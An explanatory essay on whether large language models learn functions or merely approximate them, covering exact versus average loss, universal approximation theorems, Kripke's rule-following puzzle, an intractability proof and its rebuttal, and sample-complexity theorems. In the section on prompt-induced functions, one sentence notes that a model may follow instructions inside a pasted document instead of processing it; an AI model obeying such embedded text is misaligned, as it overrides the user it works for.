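# Whether large language models learn functions or only approximate them, and what this means for reliability

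## What it means to learn a function and to approximate one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a very large body of human writing. People now ask these models questions with definite right answers, such as the sum of two figures, the tax due on an income, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers disagree about what a model learns in training that lets it answer. It may learn to compute the answer correctly for any input, much as a calculator does, or it may learn only an approximation that works well on inputs resembling its training text and goes wrong when the form of the question is unfamiliar.

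In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and two colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that current training methods lead models to approximate functions rather than learn them, which makes the models less reliable. They attribute leading models' mistakes in simple deduction to training that aims for good average performance. They have in mind ordinary tasks, such as working out an insurance payout from the policy rules, where a model that is usually right can still get a customer's payout wrong.

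### Addition done three ways

A function is a rule that assigns exactly one correct output to each admissible input, and the admissible inputs make up its domain. Addition of whole numbers, for example, assigns 1,000 to the pair 457 and 543, whether or not anyone works out the sum. A procedure is a step-by-step method for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many procedures.

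The whole numbers from 0 to 999 form one million ordered pairs. A clerk could write the sum of every pair in a table and add any two of these numbers correctly by looking up the answer, but the table would have no entry for 1,000 + 1.

A statistician might instead collect some worked sums and fit a smooth formula to them. Suppose the fit comes out as

g(a, b) = 1.0002 × (a + b) − 0.2

For 20 + 30 this gives 49.81. The formula is never far off for numbers below 1,000, and it is hardly ever exactly right.

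Schoolchildren learn to add numbers by writing one under the other, adding the digits from the right, and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. They need to remember only the 100 sums of two single digits and how to carry, and the method works for numbers of any length. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on the theory of neural networks, uses addition as its standard example of a large function that one can build from small memorised pieces and a way to combine them.

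Approximating a function means producing outputs that are close to the function's, or usually equal to them, over some range or distribution of inputs. A statistician's formula is close throughout its range but seldom exactly right. A table of values with a few misprints is exactly right almost everywhere, but a misprinted value can be off by any amount. The table is usually the better comparison for language models, because a written answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

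### Average loss and worst loss

To compare systems, researchers assign each output a loss, a number that measures how bad it is. The simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. One standard of success is then the average loss:

Average(θ) = Σₓ μ(x) · ℓ(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the system's settings (in a neural network, the weights), x for an input, μ(x) for its probability, and ℓ(x, θ) for the loss on it. The sum Σₓ runs over all admissible inputs. Statistical learning is learning judged by this average loss, where μ is normally the training distribution, which the training examples come from.

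The other standard looks at the single worst input:

Worst(θ) = maxₓ ℓ(x, θ)

The symbols mean the same as before, and maxₓ gives the largest loss on any admissible input. (If the domain is infinite, mathematicians use the supremum instead, which is the smallest number that no loss exceeds.) Exact learning is learning judged by this largest loss. If each loss is either 0 or 1, one wrong answer anywhere in the domain makes the largest loss 1. György and colleagues also cover questions with several acceptable answers, by averaging over those answers for each input before taking the largest value.

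Exact standards for learning predate modern neural networks. In 1967, E. Mark Gold, who was studying language acquisition, asked whether a learner receives enough information about an unknown language to identify it within a known class of languages. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that question a teacher and then make one guess at the target, which "must be exactly right". She contrasted this with a standard that requires only that the guess have a small error with high probability.

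A faulty adding machine shows how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose it adds numbers up to 999 correctly except when a carry from the units column has to pass through both the tens and hundreds columns, where the digits each add up to nine. Of the 100 possible digit pairs in the units column, 45 produce a carry, and in each of the other columns 10 pairs add up to nine. The machine therefore fails on 45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 of the million possible pairs of numbers. If all pairs are equally likely and a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the machine is right 99.55 per cent of the time and its average loss is 0.0045, but its worst loss is 1.

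If a bookkeeper uses the same machine to check whether two parts add up to 1,000, its error rate rises from under half a per cent to about 90 per cent, though nothing in the machine has changed. Of the 999 pairs that add up to 1,000, 900 need exactly the carry that the machine gets wrong. A pattern like this, which gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the target function, is called a shortcut. György and colleagues state the general relation that a system's worst loss on any single input equals the worst average loss that any distribution of inputs could produce. This is because a distribution can put all its weight on the input where the system does worst.

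They prefer the exact standard because the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what people will ask it, so there is no obvious μ to average over. They concede that the standard does not make sense for every task. In speech recognition, for instance, only data define the right answer, and nobody can demand correctness on all inputs. They also concede that practical use does not strictly require success in every new situation. The standard fits best where clear rules determine the answer, as in arithmetic and deduction.

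### Right answers and general rules

It is tempting to suppose that a system with perfect outputs must have found the rule, and that a system which slips has not. Neither inference holds. Whether all the outputs are right is one question. Whether a general rule produces them, meaning a mechanism that treats all inputs of a kind alike instead of a store of cases or partial patterns, is another. All four combinations of answers occur:

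| | All outputs right | Some outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A general rule produces them** | A calculator doing column addition without a fault | A person doing long multiplication who follows the method and drops a carry |
| **No general rule produces them** | The clerk's complete table of sums up to 999 | A table with gaps, where the clerk answers from the nearest entry |

People in this debate most often overlook the person with the dropped carry. She uses the same method for every pair of numbers, and her mistakes are slips in applying it. More care or a second check would remove them, but neither would fill the gaps in the clerk's table. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, a study of how people acquire functions, similarly cautions that someone who fails to reproduce a function exactly may still understand it.

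The statistician's formula is harder to classify. It applies the same rule to every input, but that rule computes a function close to addition rather than addition itself, so a general rule is not necessarily the right one.

The two questions also call for different evidence. One wrong answer is enough to show that the outputs are not all right, but on an infinite domain no number of right answers can show that they are. Showing that requires examining the mechanism or proving something about it. The one logical link between the questions depends on the size of the domain. A finite table can hold every answer for a function with a finite domain, but not the sums of all whole numbers, so any finite system that gets all those sums right must be using some kind of rule.

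### What a neural network can approximate

A well-known piece of mathematics seems at first to settle the matter in the networks' favour. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single hidden layer, a row of simple units between input and output. Such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + αₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Each of the n hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs x, with weights w, and adds a constant b. It then passes the result through σ, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. The output G(x) is the sum of the units' values, weighted by α. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f on the unit cube (where each input lies between 0 and 1) and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. This is the universal approximation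 theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same result for any closed and bounded set of inputs and for a wider choice of σ.

The guarantee holds at every point, so a network of this kind can meet a worst-case standard as well as an average one. For functions with jumps, Hornik and colleagues proved a weaker result, that the probability of a large difference between the network and the function is small. This is similar to the guarantees used in statistical learning.

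The theorem has two limits. It applies only to inputs within a fixed bound, and it proves that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them or how many units the network needs. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and strongly suspected that most problems would require astronomical numbers of terms. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of any fixed relation between input and output. Polynomials are universal approximators too, as Weierstrass proved in 1885, and so are lookup tables, as *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out. Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden unit per case can reproduce any finite list of cases exactly, so a network with a million hidden units could reproduce the clerk's table.

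Still, the line between approximating a function and computing it exactly is less sharp than the debate sometimes suggests, because rounding can make an approximation exact. For numbers up to 999, the statistician's formula is never off by more than 0.2, so rounding its output to the nearest whole number always gives the right sum. For example, 49.81 becomes 50. In general, if an approximation to a whole-number sum is off by less than 0.5 everywhere, rounding makes it exact everywhere. Cybenko used the same step for yes-or-no decisions. If a network's error is below one half, a cut-off at one half gives the correct decision for all points inside a region and all points at least a small distance outside it. Only a thin strip along the border stays in doubt. No whole-number sum falls in such a strip, because whole numbers have gaps between them.

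So on a bounded domain, a good enough approximation plus rounding is the function. Outside that domain, it can give wrong answers. For 2,000 + 2,000, the formula gives 4,000.6, which rounds to 4,001, and the error grows as the numbers get larger. A network of Cybenko's type does even worse if its σ stays between 0 and 1, because its output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its output weights, while sums of whole numbers grow without limit. An engineer can always fit a larger network to a larger range, but it will fail in the same way beyond that range. Column addition works for whole numbers of any size, given enough paper.

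### Longer inputs, new combinations, new rules

The claim that approximation fails on unfamiliar inputs needs some care, since inputs can be unfamiliar in form in quite different ways.

An input may be longer than any in training, such as a sum of two ten-digit numbers for a system that has seen only three-digit numbers. Being correct on such inputs is called length generalisation. Column addition works unchanged on these longer numbers, but the table has no entry for them and the formula's output diverges from the true sum.

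An input may also combine familiar parts in a way that training did not include. For example, a pupil may have met every pair of digits in every column but never 457 + 543. Systematicity is the property that whoever can handle one combination of parts can handle the others built the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that minds have this property and that neural networks could not achieve it. György and colleagues set the philosophical question aside and propose exact learning as a more precise statement of the goal. Of the three adders, only an incomplete table fails on a new combination. The fitted formula handles it easily because 457 and 543 lie well inside the range of its examples. Predicting a new case from its similarity to known ones is called interpolation, and it can work for many new cases.

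Applying a new rule is a different ability from handling longer inputs. Suppose the question asks for 7 + 5 in base eight, where a column carries at eight instead of ten. The answer is 14, but a pupil who applies ordinary column addition writes 12. His procedure gives the exact answer to every base-ten sum, but he must change the carrying step to use it here. A system that can adapt in this way to any rule a user might state is computing a larger function, whose input includes the rule itself. György and colleagues count the ability to draw conclusions from completely new rules among the main attractions of deductive reasoning. Success with longer sums is not evidence of this ability, and a system might well adapt to new rules on short inputs and still fail on long ones.

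### How psychologists look for a rule

Psychologists have studied how people learn functions since the 1960s, according to *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025). As with language models, the central dispute is whether people abstract a rule from the examples they see or remember the examples and answer from the most similar one.

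In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) tried to distinguish these accounts. They asked 108 students to predict how much arousal a given amount of an unknown substance would cause. Bars on a screen represented both quantities. In 200 training trials, the students saw the correct value after each prediction. The amounts could range from 0 to 100, but those used in training stayed between 30 and 70. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, a third of them inside the training range and the rest above or below it.

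The design is easiest to see in one of the three functions, a parabola that peaks at 210 for an amount of 50. Its value is about 177 at the edges of the training range and drops to about 2 at an amount of 100, which is outside that range. For 100, a student who has learned the rule should predict something very low, while one who answers from the nearest remembered case should say about 177. Inside the training range, their answers would be hard to tell apart.

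The students did extrapolate well beyond the values they had seen, roughly following the shape of the function but with systematic errors. They also differed a good deal from one another. *Function estimation*, a later study of curves that people draw by hand, reports that on the parabola some students continued along the curve while others stayed close to the output of the most similar training case. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave people five tasks of this general kind and found that a preference for rules or for remembered examples tends to carry over from task to task, independently of working memory. They also note that learners can reach near-perfect training scores with either strategy, so it is impossible to tell from those scores which one a learner is using.

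Extrapolation is a better test than that, but its results need careful interpretation. The model that best matched the results of DeLosh and colleagues stores individual examples and applies a straight-line rule only when answering, so a person may extrapolate without having formed any rule during training. Jagadish and colleagues also report that people have a well-established bias towards rising straight lines that start near zero. Someone with that bias can extend such a line correctly after very few examples because they would have guessed it anyway. The parabola is a harder test, since a learner who follows it down past the last training case must have abandoned that guess.

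## Human language use as the function being approximated

In the extrapolation experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, the students saw the correct value after every prediction. For most of a language model's training, the feedback is instead whatever a person wrote next, and that person may have been wrong. The function that developers fit the model to therefore describes how people write, rather than addition or deduction itself.

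### The next token

*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) describes a language model, at the technical level, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

For a given piece of text c, the loss in training is

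ℓ(c, θ) = −Σₜ p(t | c) · log q(t | c)

Here p(t | c) is the share of cases in which human writers continue c with the token t, and q(t | c) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to t. Developers minimise the average of this loss over all the contexts in their text, so this is statistical learning. The loss is lowest when q equals p for every token. (The shares are an idealisation. Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, with one continuation, and the model has to fill in the rest from similar contexts.)

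Many words can follow "She poured herself a cup of", including "tea" and "coffee", so the correct output for a model imitating people is a set of probabilities over possible next tokens. After "457 + 543 =", nearly everyone writes 1,000. Almost all the probability is then on one answer, and imitating people is almost the same as adding.

Developers then train the model further on questions paired with answers, on instructions, and on people's preferences between whole responses. Schlangen credits these methods, together with scale, with making it useful to treat a model's output as a response to a request, whereas earlier models only continued a text. Where a program can check an answer, developers can also reward the model for answers that pass. This changes the target from what people write to what the checker accepts, but developers still judge success by an average over the problems they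 chose.

### A price that rises and falls

Suppose the prompt is "A coat costs £100. The shop raises the price by 20 per cent, then cuts it by 20 per cent. The coat now costs £". The correct answer is 96, because the cut takes 20 per cent off 120. Many people write 100, since the cut seems to undo the rise. Say that 60 per cent of writers put 100, 35 per cent put 96 and 5 per cent put something else.

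A model that reproduces these shares exactly has a loss of 0.82 on this prompt (using natural logarithms and counting "something else" as one outcome). A model that does the arithmetic, and gives 98 per cent to the answer 96 and 1 per cent to each of the other outcomes, has a loss of 3.00, which makes it much worse at imitation. But if the developer always prints the most probable answer, the first model is wrong every time. A checker that rewards only 96 would rank the second model higher.

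A phrase that people complete with 100 in one setting is almost always followed by 96 in the answer key of a mathematics textbook. A model that imitates well must produce the number that fits each setting, so it may contain everything needed to compute the right answer, 96, and still print 100.

### Functions named in words

Schlangen builds his account of language models on this dependence on context. His "least commitment" description, which avoids deciding whether the models are intelligent or mere parrots, treats a model as a general device for approximating specialist functions that a user specifies in ordinary language. A prompt has up to three parts: a description of the task ("translate English to French"), some worked examples, and the item to process. If the user keeps the description and examples fixed and varies the item, the model and prompt together define a mapping from items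 to responses. Schlangen calls this mapping the prompt-induced function, f̂, and writes f* for the function the user had in mind. The basic question of reliability is then how closely f̂ matches f*.

Schlangen also sorts tasks by how the output relates to the input. In a transformation task, such as summarisation or translation, the input already contains the information in the output. In a categorisation task, the output is one of a few labels. An additive task requires something the input lacks, such as a remembered fact, a story, or code that has to run. An article has many acceptable summaries, so he suggests modelling summarisation as a mapping from a text to a set of summaries, whereas the user's f* in the coat example has exactly one value.

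A prompt-induced function differs from a calculator in three ways. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same item can get different responses, so f̂ is strictly a function only if the program always makes the same choice. A harmless change in the prompt's wording can produce a different f̂. The item can also replace the task, because both reach the model as text. If a user pastes in a document that contains new instructions, the model may follow them instead of translating them, whereas no input makes a calculator stop adding.

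A truly universal approximator, as Schlangen describes it, would among other things let a layperson call up any desirable function in ordinary language, and that function would behave well even on extreme inputs, whatever text the model had learned from. In 2024 he judged that no such system existed. He offers a vocabulary for the dispute over approximation without taking a side. He deliberately leaves open whether a model finds a stored function or constructs one from the prompt, and whether it interpolates between examples or generalises beyond them.

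### Epicycles

The astronomer Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the planets' paths by placing circles on circles, called epicycles. Enough epicycles can match any path as closely as desired, so a good match reveals nothing about why planets move as they do. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, report that Noam Chomsky and several other critics make the same complaint about language models. The critics argue that if a neural network can approximate anything, its success with language reveals nothing about language.

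Futrell and Mahowald call this view short-sighted, because the models learn real grammatical structure. One of their examples uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A model that counts sequences of up to four words can get this right only by luck, because "keys" is too far back. In the tests they report, GPT-2 always gave the grammatical verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79 per cent of cases when it was singular. People's accuracy on the task was 85 per cent.

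The reply seems right but limited. The theorems of Cybenko and of Hornik and colleagues don't guarantee that training will succeed, and Futrell and Mahowald note that earlier statistical models failed on these same structures, so it is informative that one kind of network succeeds. But this success doesn't show that the network uses the grammarian's rule, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that models can give correct answers by relying on shallow cues.

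The critics' objection concerns what linguists can learn from the models. Epicycles are good enough for an astronomer who only wants to know where Mars will be next month. Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, turns the comparison into an argument about reliability. He distinguishes patterns from the generators that produce them, and notes that infinitely many programs can print any finite pattern, so training data fit far too many candidates. He thinks that models mostly settle on one that fits the data but isn't the true one, and that developers then patch the failures case by case, like astronomers adding circles. He notes that self-driving car companies have logged billions of miles to fix such cases, while a person learns to drive in about 50 hours.

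Krishnan also concedes that models do learn underlying principles for some things, given enough data, though not robustly. He credits their new ability to write out intermediate steps before answering, which he regards as a search through possible programs. But the ways of reasoning are themselves patterns learned from data, so the same problem applies to them.

Krishnan's counting argument cannot settle the matter alone, because it applies to every learner. Infinitely many curves fit the points that DeLosh's students saw, and infinitely many laws fit any astronomer's records. The result depends on which candidates a learner prefers when several fit, a preference that researchers call its inductive bias. Krishnan acknowledges that neural networks have such biases, but he disagrees with more optimistic researchers about how often the biases lead to the true generator.

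### Common tasks and rare ones

Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft from April 2026, proposes a theory of when models fail. On this theory, a model succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contain similar enough tasks. Cunningham breaks this down into two claims, that models have more training data than people and that they generalise less well from it.

The theory separates how hard a task is from how rarely people face it. Rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham suggests that a typical person might be slightly better at chess than at "chmess", a version with altered rules, while a typical model should be far better at chess because so much of its skill comes from imitation. Under this theory, models should also struggle with tasks that take people a long time, because longer tasks have more parts and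 are more likely to include a rare one. If 2 per cent of all parts are rare and they turn up independently, a task with five parts avoids them 90 per cent of the time and a task with a hundred parts only 13 per cent of the time.

Cunningham makes an exception for rare tasks that a model can split into common ones. For example, few people have ever asked someone to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia in the same request, but multiplication questions and questions about capital cities are both common.

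The exception weakens the image of a lookup table more than it first seems to. Multiplication is a common task, but this particular product, 109,824, is surely rare in written text. Calling it familiar assumes that a model treats one multiplication much like another, which is the point in question when people ask whether it has learned the function. A table with one entry for "multiplication" could hold a fully general procedure there. The theory also needs a measure of similarity that researchers fix before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can explain any success or failure by adjusting what counts as similar. The prediction about chmess avoids this problem because anyone can tell beforehand that chess is the more common game.

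### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers, especially among those who study the inner workings of networks, hold nearly the opposite view. They think training succeeds because it amounts to a search for short programs that explain the data. They use "program" to mean a computation, such as column addition, built from simple parts that each handle only a few inputs and can serve many purposes.

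In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program consistent with its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. This method is uncomputable, but the hypothesis is that gradually adjusting a network's weights produces similar results in a completely different way.

One argument that networks learn algorithms is based on their size. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of many variables, any method needs a number of adjustable values that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Working networks handle enormous numbers of variables with far fewer adjustable values than that, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Functions that a compact program can compute have the right kind of structure, because a network of moderate size can represent any such program. As direct evidence, researchers have also found recognisable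 algorithms in small networks.

The weak point is the word "short". No known definition of simplicity has been shown to match the solutions that training tends to find, and a short program can be very hard to find. For example, one line of code can compute the parity of a few bits in a long string, but learning to do so from noisy examples is notoriously difficult when the learner isn't told which bits matter.

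People wrote the text, so the program that best explains it is a model of people doing sums, including their mistakes, such as dropped carries. Even a perfect search would therefore not necessarily find arithmetic. On the coat prompt, the best-fitting program would give 100 more often than 96. It would probably contain correct arithmetic as a part, because explaining textbooks and describing people's errors both require the right answer. But which answer it gave would depend on the context and on later training.

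### Whether an imitator can have the function

A language model that only imitates usage may still have the functions that usage follows, though people sometimes argue that it cannot. A pupil, for example, can learn to add by copying her teacher's worked sums. The structure of the training loss gives a better reason to doubt that argument.

There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers. No collection of text contains more than a small fraction of their sums, so a model cannot predict the answers well by memorizing them. If each digit is one token, guessing evenly among the ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3 per digit, while adding correctly brings the loss close to zero. Training therefore pushes the weights towards computing sums wherever correct worked examples are common and varied.

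Training on human text puts almost no pressure on a model to learn a function when the cases that depend on it are rare. Suppose one token in ten million depends on a carry through eight columns of an addition, and a model gets every one of these tokens wrong, with a loss of 5 each time. This raises its average loss by only 0.0000005. The model could stay in that state indefinitely and still score very well on the measure its developers use. A model that imitates human text can have the function, but low loss on that text doesn't prove that it does.

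The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. She believes that by "plus" she has always meant addition. Kripke defines another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

A speaker asked for 68 + 57 says 125, and a sceptic asks what makes this, and not 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant by "+" before. She cannot point to her earlier sums, because they all fit both addition and a function that gives 5 here. If she says she was counting two heaps together, the sceptic can invent a deviant version of "counting" as well. Her dispositions don't help much either, because they are finite (some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime) and include a disposition to make mistakes.

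No finite record of use, then, settles which function a speaker follows. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about psychology, that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions. Since this holds for people too, it cannot be a special objection to language models. Kripke applied the puzzle to calculating machines as well. A machine is finite and can break down, but its states alone don't determine what counts as a breakdown, which depends on what its designer intended. Nobody designs a language model to compute a particular function for sums, so the standard has to come from whoever asks the question, as Schlangen's f* does. If a user says she wants ordinary addition, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57.

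Those who think people and models differ can appeal to the distinction between competence and performance, which Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is what she actually says, including slips caused by tiredness or limited memory. Futrell and Mahowald report the argument that people have an error-free competence behind their mistakes while networks do not. They answer that one can draw the same distinction in a network, for instance between the information its internal values contain and how well a simple read-out extracts it. They add that nobody observes human competence directly either; linguists infer it from performance.

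In another of their examples, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower. This doesn't show that the model lacks grammar, because the second string uses rarer words. Comparisons that control for word choice, like the one with the keys and the cabinet, lead to a different conclusion. The opposite mistake is to excuse any error as a slip of performance. That explanation has content only if it predicts something, such as fewer errors when the speaker or model has room to write out the steps. Even if an error is a slip of performance, it still affects a customer who receives the wrong insurance payout.

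### A claimed proof that imitation is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues reject the project of building a human-like mind by learning from examples. They claim to have proved mathematically that this is intractable, meaning the time and data needed grow beyond any practical limit as situations become more complex.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. Her program must fit within a size limit K. Each situation is a string of n zeros and ones, and for each situation s there is a set Bₛ of human-like behaviours within the set B of all behaviours. She succeeds if, with more than negligible probability, she finds an algorithm A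 for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The required success rate is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random plus a small margin, ε(n), that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low bar. With two possible behaviours, one of them right, n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the required rate is 50.01 per cent.

The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of example strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient program of at most a given size labels every string correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, under the standard assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

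Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could feed it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, run it several times, test each resulting algorithm on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, the first case would hold. If not, the second would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They extend the conclusion to individual abilities such as language and reasoning.

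Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but can be any distribution that appears in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem in the proof. A method for learning human behaviour needs to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Nothing in the argument shows that such a method would also work on the artificial distributions used in the proof, so the contradiction never arises. If D can be any distribution, the theorem shows that some functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

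Guerzhoy adds that the mathematics of the proof would stay the same if human-like intelligence were replaced with classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that learning to classify them is intractable, yet networks learned to do it years ago. A defender could reply that intractability concerns growth with n and that ImageNet has a fixed size. Even if that reply succeeds, the confusion over D remains and is enough to defeat the proof as a result about people.

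He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he sees large obstacles to repairing the proof. A new proof would have to account for inductive biases, since a method that suits the data may succeed where a blind search would fail. It would also need a precise definition of "human-like". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that no universal definition exists, and that a system might reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations.

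Someone might defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so records of their behaviour must include some functions that no one could learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out so many algorithms in their heads. They use pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data includes the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Text about the coat that includes the line "20 per cent of 120 is 24" gives a learner more information than the figure 96 alone.

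## What mathematics says about learning a function from examples

Guerzhoy objected that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues covers every possible distribution of behaviour, while a learner of human behaviour has to handle only one. György and colleagues avoid this objection by fixing in advance the distribution that the examples come from. They consider functions with definite answers and prove theorems about how many examples a learner needs before it gets every input right. A learner here is any method that turns labelled examples into a function, so the theorems apply to neural networks and every other such method.

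### One string in a million

One simple result concerns functions that take a string of d zeros and ones and return 0 or 1. There are two candidate functions. The first returns 0 for every string, and the second returns 1 for the string of all zeros and 0 for the rest. The learner receives random strings, all equally likely, labeled by one of the candidates, and has to find out which one.

With d = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings. After 100,000 random examples, there is still a 91 per cent chance that the all-zeros string has not come up. If it has not, every label is 0 under both candidates, so the learner can only guess between them. More generally, by Proposition 3.1, every learner has a substantial probability of failing on one of the two candidates unless the number of examples grows in proportion to 2ᵈ, which is about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

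By the average standard, the same task is easy. Both candidates are linear classifiers, which multiply each bit by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and return 1 if the total is at least zero. If a linear classifier fits all n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average loss is at most a constant times

d · log(n/δ) / n

This holds for any distribution and any linear target. For d = 100, about d² = 10,000 examples (ignoring constants and logarithms) bring the average loss below 1 per cent. A statistical learner can ignore inputs too rare to appear in training, because they are also too rare to affect the average.

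György and colleagues point out that the distribution in this example covers every string, and that this is still far from sufficient for learning the function. Gaps in the training data, which developers usually blame for a model's failures, therefore don't explain this failure.

### Greater than, or greater than or equal

The all-zeros example is a little unfair, because the learner may see only one label for a very long time. György and colleagues therefore give another example, in which both labels are common.

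Two whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 can each be written with 16 bits and joined into one 32-bit string. The function "greater than or equal" returns 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and "greater than" returns 1 only if the left number is larger. Each function returns 1 for about half of the possible strings. Both are linear classifiers, and they can share the same weights (powers of two, positive for the left number and negative for the right) with constants that differ by one. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which is true of 65,536 of the 4.29 billion possible strings, or 1 in 65,536.

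A system that has learned the wrong one of these functions is right on about 99.998 per cent of random pairs and wrong on every equal pair. If a tax rule applies to incomes of £50,000 or more, such a system gets it wrong for everyone who earns exactly £50,000. Salaries tend to be round numbers, so this may be many people.

Theorem 3.2 gives the number of examples needed to avoid this. Let p be the probability that a random input falls where two candidate functions differ. If the learner receives n examples and

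n < 1 / (2p)

then for at least one of the two functions it fails with probability at least 1/4. Here p is 1/65,536, so the limit is 32,768 examples. When there are more than two candidates, the closest pair sets the limit.

The proof uses the probability that none of n independent examples falls where the functions differ. This probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np and therefore more than 1/2 when n is below the limit. When no example falls there, both functions give the examples the same labels, so the learner cannot tell the functions apart, and whatever it returns is wrong for at least one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to more than 1/2, so at least one exceeds 1/4.

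After 32,768 random examples, a learner still has about a 61 per cent chance of having met no equal pair. It needs about 256,000 before the same argument allows a failure rate below 1 per cent. Each extra bit per number doubles these example counts, so for 64-bit numbers the limit of 32,768 rises to 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion. György and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are unavoidable on some problems and are not the fault of a particular learner.

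### The price of having no preference

Theorem 3.2 does not rule out a learner that succeeds on one particular target. For example, a learner that always returns "greater than or equal", whatever examples it gets, is perfect when that is the target. György and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, one learner that succeeds at one task, reasoning in natural language, would be enough. They respond with Theorem 3.3, which concerns learners that start without a preference for any particular target.

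A learner is symmetric under a change to its data if applying the change before training has the same effect as applying it to the learned function afterwards. For example, a learner has label symmetry if swapping the labels 0 and 1 in its training data also swaps its predictions.

Swapping the 0s and 1s in the input strings turns each number k into 65,535 − k. This reverses the order of the numbers, so "greater than or equal" becomes "less than or equal". Swapping the labels as well gives "greater than". The two functions, "greater than or equal" and "greater than", must be equally hard for a learner that is symmetric under both changes. With fewer than 32,768 random examples, such a learner must fail on one of them with probability at least 1/4, so it must fail on each with at least that probability. Theorem 3.3 extends this reasoning to any group of symmetries that leaves the distribution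 of inputs unchanged.

Common learners have symmetries of this kind. According to György and colleagues, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, treats no token as special before training and has label symmetry on yes-or-no tasks. Multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers like the one Cybenko studied, are symmetric with respect to the order of the input bits, so a similar limit applies to them. György and colleagues regard the theorem as a precise form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that general-purpose networks lack the biases that systematicity requires, though the theorem applies to any symmetric learner, not only to networks.

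But a language model already trained on a large amount of text no longer has these symmetries. Its weights treat 0 and 1 differently, and its training text included the phrase "greater than or equal" along with explanations of what it means. The theorem limits what an untrained network can learn from random labelled examples, but not what a trained model can do when the comparison appears in a prompt.

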